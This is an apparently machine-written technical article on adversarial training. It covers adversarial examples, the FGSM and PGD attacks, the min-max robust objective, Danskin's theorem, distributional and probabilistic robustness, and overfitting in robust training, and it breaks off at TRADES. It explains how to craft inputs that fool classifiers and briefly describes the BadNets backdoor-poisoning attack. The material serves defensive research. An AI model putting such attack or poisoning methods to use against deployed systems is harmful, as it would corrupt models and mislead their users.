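# Adversarial Training Against Worst-Case Inputs, from Bounded Perturbations to Fully Constructed Instances

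## What adversarial training is and what it defends against

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning system more reliable by repeatedly searching for inputs on which it does badly and training it on them. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, after discovering in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network mislabel a picture. The adversary is whatever chooses these inputs, which can be a person, a search procedure or a second network. In most research it is a search procedure that the system's developers run, and there doesn't have to be a real attacker.

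Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The other two are randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction over noisy copies of an input, and formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no harmful input exists within given limits. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs to some extent and requires more computation. Vassilev and colleagues regard designing models that resist attack without losing accuracy as an open problem.

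### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. For a grey image of a handwritten digit, the input is a list of 784 pixel values (28 rows of 28) and the label is one of the ten digits. A neural network computes this function using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and typically returns a probability for each label.

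The loss measures how wrong the network is on one example. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a large set of labelled examples. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

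One can also hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Anyone who has the gradient knows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to make the classifier more wrong.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

People had studied ways of fooling learned classifiers long before deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace the subject to a 1988 paper and to work on spam filters in 2004. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that surprisingly small changes to an image could fool a deep network. They took a picture and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The smallest change generally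 can't be found exactly for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. In one example, they made changes that are hard to see to a random selection of photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled all of them "ostrich".

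They named such inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that an adversary designs to produce a wrong output, though in work on images it nearly always means a slightly altered copy of a correctly classified image.

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes reduced accuracy far more than random noise on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%. Some adversarial examples also fooled networks they were not made for. The researchers trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data, then tested examples made for one network on a network trained on the other half. With the changes at their original size, these examples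 caused only 5.9% errors. When the changes were enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

A much cheaper search followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes the gradient with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

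x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the loss. In their illustration, which became the best-known picture in the field, a network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then applied the formula with ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

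Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such small changes matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. If the adversary moves each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by 3.9. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by εm√n, or 0.14, which is 28 times smaller. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

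Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed with the earlier paper, which had suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary inputs. As they increased ε, they found broad, continuous regions of error instead. The linear account may be incomplete. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that classifiers rely on features of the data that do not match human perception.

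### The training loop

Adversarial training uses the attack to generate training data. For each labelled example, the training program holds the network's parameters fixed and searches the allowed changes for a version with a high loss. It then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on that version, using the original label. For the next example, it searches again against the updated network. This new search is essential because inputs that fooled the network before may no longer do so, while others may now fool it.

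Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a version of this. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it, and mixed it into the training set. A small network trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on ordinary MNIST test digits, against 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a standard penalty on large parameters. But their search for adversarial examples took too much computation to use extensively.

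The one-step method made the loop practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on its altered copy. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Accuracy on unaltered digits also improved slightly, which mostly does not happen in later, harder settings. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The 17.9% also applies only to the one-step search that had supplied the training examples, and a more thorough search might find failures that the training had not addressed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used projected gradient descent, which searches in many small steps, and trained on the altered images instead of the originals.

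Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation than adversarial training, but it gave almost no protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it. They trained one network with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, and another with noise drawn evenly from the range between −ε and +ε. The error rates on adversarial examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence. As in the linear example, the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out. A random change therefore almost never points in the damaging direction, and the network hardly ever trains on a damaging input.

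Adversarial training differs in purpose from ordinary data augmentation, in which developers add shifted or cropped copies of their training images to imitate variation they expect in use. The method for making those copies stays the same throughout training. Adversarial examples would hardly ever occur naturally, and the method for making them depends on the network's current weaknesses. Adversarial training is more similar to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision technique that trains more heavily on the examples a model gets wrong. However, hard-negative mining can only choose among existing examples, whereas the adversary makes new ones.

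Adversarial training defends against evasion attacks, in which the adversary changes only the inputs to a finished model. The developers add strange inputs to the training set themselves, with correct labels. Data poisoning is easy to confuse with this because it also puts strange inputs into the training set, but in a poisoning attack an outsider corrupts the data so that the finished model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues describe BadNets, a 2017 attack in which the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The finished classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

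### Average case and worst case

A model with a low average loss can still perform terribly on particular inputs, and ordinary testing may never find them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost certainly look like one that never fails. An adversary who deliberately searches for a failure has a much better chance of finding one.

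Adversarial examples matter even where nobody would bother to attack, because if a strong adversary tries hard to break a system and fails, that is good evidence that bad luck will not break it either. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a fair estimate of average performance, but the exact worst case usually takes too much computation to find, so a failed search may mean either that the system is robust or that the search was weak. Carlini and colleagues note that most published defences soon turned out to have had faulty evaluations.

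### What the adversary may change

No classifier can withstand an adversary who can do anything, such as rewrite its parameters or replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, what it may change and what it knows. The adversary may want to cause any error or one particular error. For example, the maker of a malicious program only wants a detector to misclassify it as harmless.

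For images, the usual threat model starts from a given example and allows only small changes. The changes it allows form the perturbation set, and the size of that set, ε, is its radius. To measure size one needs a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into a single length. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The l-2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the square root. For an image of three pixels:

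| Change to the three pixels | l-infinity norm | l-2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.04, 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| +0.04, +0.04, −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.069 |
| +0.06, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An l-infinity radius of 0.04 admits the first two rows but not the third, while an l-2 radius of 0.06 admits the first and third but not the second. The l-infinity adversary may change every pixel slightly. The l-2 adversary is limited in the overall size of the change but may concentrate it in one place. A typical l-infinity limit for colour images is 8/255 per pixel value, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier still gets right after an attack, which means little unless they also state the attack and the perturbation set.

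Real attackers do not limit their changes by a norm. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to test and because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Passing such a test does not guarantee robustness to realistic attacks, so a good score within a small radius is a modest achievement for security.

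### What the adversary knows

In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box category, for an adversary without even direct access to the model, and explains that white-box tests are the most common because they permit the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately.

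An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack, and 95.7% when the adversary had to craft its examples on a separately trained copy of the network. Hiding the network gives limited protection, though, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the long-standing assumption in security engineering that the enemy knows the design. A defence may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, but its method should be presumed public.

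### When the adversary may choose everything

In all these cases, the adversary starts from an existing example and stays close to it, so the correct label stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the labelling in adversarial training as a rule of thumb that copies labels from nearby points, so an image almost identical to a picture of a panda is also labelled "panda".

Some systems have to work on inputs that resemble no given example. An online algorithm, which must make each decision before the rest of its input arrives, often has a guarantee that covers every possible input. In *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training*, Zuzic, Wang and colleagues (2020) set out to learn such an algorithm for selling advertising slots. They point out that an adversary with no limit on its perturbations is in effect constructing new instances, where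 an instance is one whole input, such as a full sequence of bids. A constructed instance has no nearby example to take a label from, and an algorithm may do poorly on it only because no algorithm could have done well.

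## The robust optimisation objective

For an adversary that may only alter given examples, one formula sets out the goal of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The objective is easiest to read from the inside out. An example x has the correct label y, and δ is a change to x from the perturbation set S. L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with parameters θ on the changed example, scored against the original label. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed δ that gives the highest loss while the parameters stay fixed. E is the average over examples drawn from the data distribution D. D is unknown, so in practice developers average over their training set. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to make this average worst-case loss as low as possible.

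Because the maximum is inside the average, the adversary picks a separate change for each example, and it knows the model's parameters when it does. Replacing the maximum with an average over random changes gives training on noisy copies of the examples, which barely helped when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it.

A low value of the objective limits how often any adversary can cause an error. When a classifier gets an example wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average worst-case loss is 0.05, the adversary can cause errors on at most 0.05/0.69 of the examples, about 7%, whatever search method it uses. This limit holds only when the loss is the true maximum, not the lower value that a weak search finds. It also applies only on average, so the classifier could still fail completely on some rare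 kind of picture.

### Where the objective comes from

Mądry and colleagues trace this type of problem to the statistician Abraham Wald. In papers from 1939 and 1945, Wald treated statistics as choosing a decision rule without knowing the true state of the world. He studied rules that minimise the maximum risk, which is the highest expected loss over all possible states. Robust optimisation applies the same principle to planning and engineering problems with uncertain data. An engineer who knows only that a load will be between 90 and 110 tonnes looks for the design that does best at the worst load in that range, rather than planning only for 100. Mądry and colleagues cite the 2009 book *Robust Optimization* by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski as an overview of the field.

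Classifiers of this kind are older than the discovery of adversarial images. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) cite robust classifiers from 2002 onwards, and they want such classifiers partly because spammers alter messages to get past filters. In 2015 two research groups used a min-max problem to train neural networks. According to Mądry and colleagues, both thought the inner maximisation might be too hard to solve and settled for a one-step search.

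Most later work adopted the formula as its starting point, largely because it lets researchers compare attacks and defences that had looked unrelated. The fast gradient sign method is a single step towards the inner maximum. Projected gradient descent takes many steps of size α, and after each one it returns to the nearest allowed input:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Π is the projection. For an l-infinity set of radius ε, it cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. The original search by Szegedy and colleagues is closely related to the inner maximisation. They fixed the wrong label and minimised the size of the change, whereas the inner maximisation limits the size and maximises the loss.

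The min-max formulation also covers defences. Training on fast-gradient examples amounts to solving the min-max problem with a linear approximation of the loss around each example, and training against several attacks at once approximates the inner maximum more thoroughly. One can then ask which perturbation set a defence covers and how close its search gets to the maximum. Earlier papers mostly reported resistance to particular attacks, which left open whether a new attack would succeed.

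### A linear classifier, worked by hand

The inner maximisation has an exact solution for a linear classifier. For example, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and returns the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The input x = (1, 1) has the true label +1. Its margin, the true label times the score, is 1. A negative margin would mean an error. The cross-entropy for two labels is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.31 here.

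An adversary with l-infinity radius ε lowers x₁ by ε, because x₁ has a positive weight, and raises x₂ by ε, because x₂ has a negative one. The score falls by 2ε + ε = 3ε.

| Radius | Worst input | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 1.3) | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The classifier starts to fail on this example once the radius passes 1/3. The weights (1, 0) also give a score of 1 and an ordinary loss of 0.31, so the ordinary loss on this example does not favour either choice. At radius 0.3, however, the worst-case margin for (1, 0) is 0.7 and the worst-case loss is 0.40, against 0.64 for (2, −1). The outer minimisation therefore favours (1, 0).

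The same steps work for any linear classifier with weights w and an offset b. A change δ alters the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum of terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ, one per input. Each term is lowest at δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ), where it equals −ε|wᵢ|. Adding them up, the adversary can lower the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where the l-1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example this norm is 3. Since the logistic loss rises whenever the margin falls, the lowest margin gives the highest loss, and the robust objective becomes

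min_(w,b) E [ ln(1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b) )) ]

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result and noted that the fast gradient sign method is exact for such a model. Their printed formula also multiplies the penalty by y, which gives the right sign only for the label +1. For an l-2 adversary, the penalty is ε‖w‖₂ instead. For w = (2, −1) this norm is √5, about 2.24, so the classifier withstands l-2 changes up to a radius of about 0.45.

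### Robustness and regularisation

Statisticians had long penalised large weights for a different reason, to keep a model from fitting the noise in its training data. This is called regularisation, and it usually adds a multiple of a norm of w to the loss. The robust objective puts the penalty inside the loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that this makes the penalty shrink as the classifier becomes confident. When ε‖w‖₁ is 0.9, the penalty adds 0.33 to the loss on an example with a margin of 1, but less than 0.0001 on an example with a margin of 10. An ordinary l-1 penalty with the same coefficient adds 0.9 whatever the margin. In the MNIST experiments with ε = 0.25, an ordinary l-1 penalty on the first layer was already too strong with a coefficient of 0.0025.

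Xu and colleagues found conditions under which the two are exactly equivalent. They studied support vector machines, which in their basic form are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Their adversary has a single budget c to divide among all the training examples, so the sizes of its changes must add up to no more than c. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, the highest total loss the adversary can cause is

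c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − marginᵢ)

This is the ordinary regularised objective. The norm on w depends on how one measures the changes. Measuring them in the l-infinity norm gives the l-1 norm on w, and measuring them in the l-2 norm gives the l-2 norm.

The proof uses the fact that the hinge loss rises by one unit for each unit of margin lost on a misclassified example. The adversary can therefore add c‖w‖ to the total loss by using its whole budget on one such example, and it can't do better by splitting the budget. The condition on the training data ensures that there is always a misclassified example to attack. An adversary with a separate budget of c for each of m examples is much stronger, and Xu and colleagues warn that planning for it can mean a penalty coefficient as large as mc, which they consider overly cautious. Adversarial training normally gives every example its own budget, so the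 exact equivalence does not apply to it.

The same three researchers proved a similar result for regression in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008). The Lasso fits a linear model with an l-1 penalty, which sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero. They showed that it solves a robust optimisation problem in which an adversary may disturb each input variable separately, within a limit on the total disturbance to that variable across all the data. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) includes regression with an l-2 penalty as another familiar method that is equivalent to robust optimisation.

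There is no such formula for a deep network. The damage from δ depends on the whole network and on the input, so a developer has to search for the worst δ and then work out how to adjust the parameters in response.

### Why training on the worst example found can work

Lowering the worst-case loss requires its gradient with respect to the parameters, but changing the parameters also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, shows that one can often ignore the change in δ when computing the gradient.

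Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example after the change δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then the rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction h is the largest value of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ\*) over all the worst changes δ\*. If there is only one worst change, this simplifies to

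∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ\*)

So the program can find the worst example, treat it as fixed, and take an ordinary training step on it. We can check this with the linear classifier, whose worst-case margin at radius 0.3 is w₁ + w₂ − 0.3(|w₁| + |w₂|). Near w = (2, −1), the gradient of this margin is (1 − 0.3, 1 + 0.3) = (0.7, 1.3). With the input fixed at the worst case, (0.7, 1.3), the margin is 0.7w₁ + 1.3w₂, which has the same gradient.

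Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks where its gradient does not exist. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training will practically never land on one.

The search is a more serious problem because it usually stops at a local maximum, a change that raises the loss more than nearby changes do but may not be the worst in S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem then does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller set around it, so a step computed there still makes progress against an adversary confined to that set. This is correct, but the loss may rise elsewhere in S. The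 general version of the theorem, which allows for kinks, also requires a global maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which choosing the wrong input produces a gradient of zero, and training stalls.

Several changes can also tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues covered this case with a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst change lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) showed with a counterexample that the corollary is false. Volkan Cevher, a co-author of that paper, presents a very simple version in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let θ be a single number, let δ range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be θδ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every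 δ is equally bad, so an adversary may return δ = 1, where the gradient is 1. A step of any size against this gradient makes θ negative and raises the worst-case loss.

In the original proof, Mądry and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and wrongly concluded that it must always fall in the opposite direction. This holds when only one perturbation maximises the loss, but when several do, the worst-case loss can rise in both directions.

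Suppose a model has two parameters, and two altered versions of a picture tie for the highest loss, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of −t(1, 2) lowers the loss on the first version by 5t but raises it on the second by 3t, so the highest loss rises. A step of −t(1, 0), which follows the average of the two gradients, lowers both losses by t. Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, takes a similar approach. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it collects several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients.

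Near-ties seem to be common in practice. Cevher reports that searches from different starting points find changes that are far apart but have similar losses, and Mądry and colleagues had seen the same. Yet the correction has mattered less in practice than in theory. Latorre and colleagues found that their method made faster progress early in training on some smooth networks, but ordinary training with projected gradient descent still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales signals inside the network. They write that current theory cannot explain this.

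Danskin's theorem also covers only small steps. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the classifier and the adversary instead take turns making their best response to each other, training may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

One way to recover the theorem's conditions is to change the adversary's limits. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) let the adversary alter the whole data distribution. They minimise the highest average loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the original. This distance is the smallest average movement of examples needed to turn one distribution into another, with each movement measured, for example, by squared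 distance. The adversary can move some examples a long way and leave others alone as long as the average stays within ρ, whereas the objective of Mądry and colleagues sets the same limit for every example.

For deep networks this problem is intractable at an arbitrary ρ. Sinha and colleagues therefore charge the adversary a price γ for movement instead of capping it. For an original example z₀, the inner maximisation becomes

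max_z [ L(θ, z) − γ · c(z, z₀) ]

where c is the cost of the move. As the adversary moves away from z₀, the loss may curve upwards, but the cost term always curves downwards. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the downward curve wins everywhere. The expression then has a single peak, which an ordinary gradient search will find, and with only one worst input Danskin's theorem applies.

The method also gives a certificate. For any γ, the worst average loss within distance ρ is at most γρ plus the average of the penalised maximum, so one can calculate a limit on the damage from untried attacks. But a high γ keeps the adversary close to the original examples, and Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness. The method also requires smooth networks. For ReLU networks, they prove that finding the worst change is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless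 P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) let the adversary pick a probability distribution over changes to each example instead of a single change. They prove that the minimum of the robust objective stays the same, so training does not strictly need to find the single worst input. In one version, the best distribution gives no weight to changes whose loss is below a threshold and weights each of the others by how far its loss exceeds the threshold.

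### Probabilistic robustness

A classifier can fail on only a small part of the perturbation set. In the linear example, suppose the changes to (1, 1) are spread evenly over the square of radius 0.5. The classifier fails where 2δ₁ − δ₂ is below −1, a triangle covering 6.25% of the square. The standard objective still counts the example as a failure.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose tolerating such corners. They choose a probability distribution over the perturbation set and a tolerance ρ (here a share of the changes, not a distance), and count an example as an error only if more than that share of the changes fool the classifier. The linear example passes with ρ = 0.1 and fails with ρ = 0.05. For a general loss, they replace the maximum with the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the changes.

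"Probabilistically Robust Learning" argues that a few rare changes to the input account for most of the ordinary accuracy lost in worst-case training. It also proves that its method, which tolerates failure on a small share of changes, needs no more training data than ordinary learning, while worst-case robustness can require an arbitrarily large amount. The method is therefore attractive against random disturbances, but it is much weaker against an attacker who can search for the rare changes that cause failure. With images, those changes usually make up such a small share of the allowed set that a classifier could meet a very low tolerance and still fail on every image under attack.

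### Whether the two sides share one objective

The min-max formula describes a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains exactly what the classifier loses. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this formulation is a mistake when the loss is cross-entropy. Developers care about the error rate, but an error is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient. They instead use a smooth loss that is never lower than the error (after suitable scaling, in the case of cross-entropy). This works for the classifier, because lowering an upper bound on the error keeps the error down too. But the adversary can raise the upper bound without causing any errors.

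Their example uses ten labels. One allowed change to the input gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one other label 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, so the classifier still answers correctly, with a loss of 2.21. Another allowed change gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong label 0.51, so the classifier answers wrongly, but the loss is only 0.71. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change, even though only the second causes an error.

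Robey and colleagues instead have the adversary maximise the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. It searches once for each wrong label and keeps the best result. If the true maximum is positive, the change that achieves it is an adversarial example; otherwise, no allowed change is one. The classifier still trains on cross-entropy, so the two sides no longer optimise the same quantity. In their tests, this method gave about the same robust accuracy as standard training when they kept the best version of each network.

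The flaw in the usual objective is real, but it matters only when there are more than two labels. With two, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls, so both adversaries choose the same input and the linear example is unchanged. Even with more labels, the new guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which is still as hard as before for a deep network.

### What the objective takes as given

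Every version of the objective needs a starting example and its correct label, which stays the same whatever the adversary does. δ is a change to some x, and even the adversary of Sinha and colleagues moves existing examples, subject to a penalty. Sinha and colleagues make the fixed label explicit by setting an infinite penalty on any move that alters it. Each version also requires choosing the perturbation set, or the penalty or probability distribution that replaces it, before training.

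In the linear example, the adversary with radius 0.5 moved (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), where the answer −1 counted as an error only because +1 was correct at (1, 1). Choosing a radius of 0.5 assumes that +1 is also correct at (0.5, 1.5), and the formula cannot show whether it is.

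## Training against small bounded perturbations, and what it has achieved

Small changes to a photograph usually leave its original label correct. The practical difficulty is making the inner maximisation strong while using little enough compute to repeat it at every update.

### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by ε in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random image in the perturbation set and makes many smaller moves of size α, with a new gradient and a projection each time. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 255, the radius is 8 and α is 2. Each value may then move up to 8 either way from the original, but not below 0 or above 255. One step might do this to three pixel values:

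| Original value | Allowed range | Current value | Gradient | After the move | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 to 108 | 107 | positive | 109 | 108 |
| 200 | 192 to 208 | 195 | positive | 197 | 197 |
| 3 | 0 to 11 | 1 | negative | −1 | 0 |

The program then computes a new gradient at the image (108, 197, 0). If the gradient for the first value is now negative, that value moves back to 106. FGSM can't make this correction, because it moves to the edge of the set in one step, using only the gradient at the original image. For an l-2 set, the projection shrinks the whole change by a single factor. With a radius of 0.5, a change of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (0.3, 0.4).

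### The 2017 experiments

Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they used an l-infinity radius of 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 8/255, with 7 steps of 2/255. With ordinary training, the same MNIST network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, and FGSM reduced this to 6.4%. After adversarial training, the results were:

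| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest attack on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. On CIFAR-10 it took 20 steps.

These were large improvements at the time, but the results differed greatly between the two datasets. MNIST is unusually easy to defend because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white, so a network can undo most changes of up to 0.3 by rounding each pixel. This does not work on colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network failed on more than half of the images under attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images was about 8 points below the 95.2% that the same design reached with ordinary training.

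A search that stops at local maxima might depend heavily on where it starts. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The searches ended about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, yet the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The losses were also much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

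The experiment could not rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss, which gradient searches would be unlikely to find. For this CIFAR-10 result, though, the conjecture has held up fairly well. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* gives the model's accuracy as 44% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a stronger combination of attacks, which is less than two points below the original figure.

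Network size mattered a great deal. A simple boundary may separate two groups of points but cut through the small boxes around those points, and separating the boxes takes a more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

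Training against FGSM failed at the larger radii. The networks learned to handle the narrow range of images that FGSM produces, but they did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD. At small radii, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar images, and training against FGSM is then reasonable.

### Cost and overfitting

Every PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Training with seven steps therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with 40 steps takes about 41 times as much. Researchers soon developed methods that need less. One uses the same backward pass to change the image and to update the parameters. Another takes only one step but starts it from a random point in the perturbation set, which makes one-step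 training work at radii where plain FGSM training fails.

One-step training can still collapse suddenly, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD falls almost to zero, often within one pass through the training data, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high. For example, suppose the loss is 0.1 + 4t(1 − t), where t is the distance moved towards the edge of the set, from 0 at the original image to 1 at the edge. The loss rises from 0.1 to 1.1 halfway and then falls back to 0.1. At the original image the gradient points outwards, so a one-step attack jumps to the edge and finds a loss of only 0.1. Training on the image at the edge doesn't directly penalize the high loss in the middle. PGD with steps of 0.25 would stop at the peak.

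Developers can guard against the collapse by regularly testing the network with PGD and going back to an earlier version when accuracy drops. They can also add a penalty when the gradients at nearby points differ, which makes the loss less likely to curve in this way.

Training against PGD has a slower problem called robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that robust accuracy on the test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Long training usually harms ordinary image classifiers much less. Stopping at the peak gave PGD training about the same robust accuracy as most of the newer methods presented as improvements on it. A common way to find the peak is to set aside 1,024 training images, attack them with 40 steps of PGD after each round of training, and keep the version of the network that does best.

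In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on the gap between the average worst-case loss on the training data and on new data. One term in this bound grows with the perturbation radius and the length of training, and does not vanish as the training set gets larger. The actual gap may be far below the bound, and larger training sets have helped a great deal in practice.

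### TRADES

In 2019 researchers introduced TRADES, a training method that separates two ways of failing. A classifier can get the original image wrong, or it can get the original right and change its answer somewhere in the perturbation set. TRADES has one term for each:

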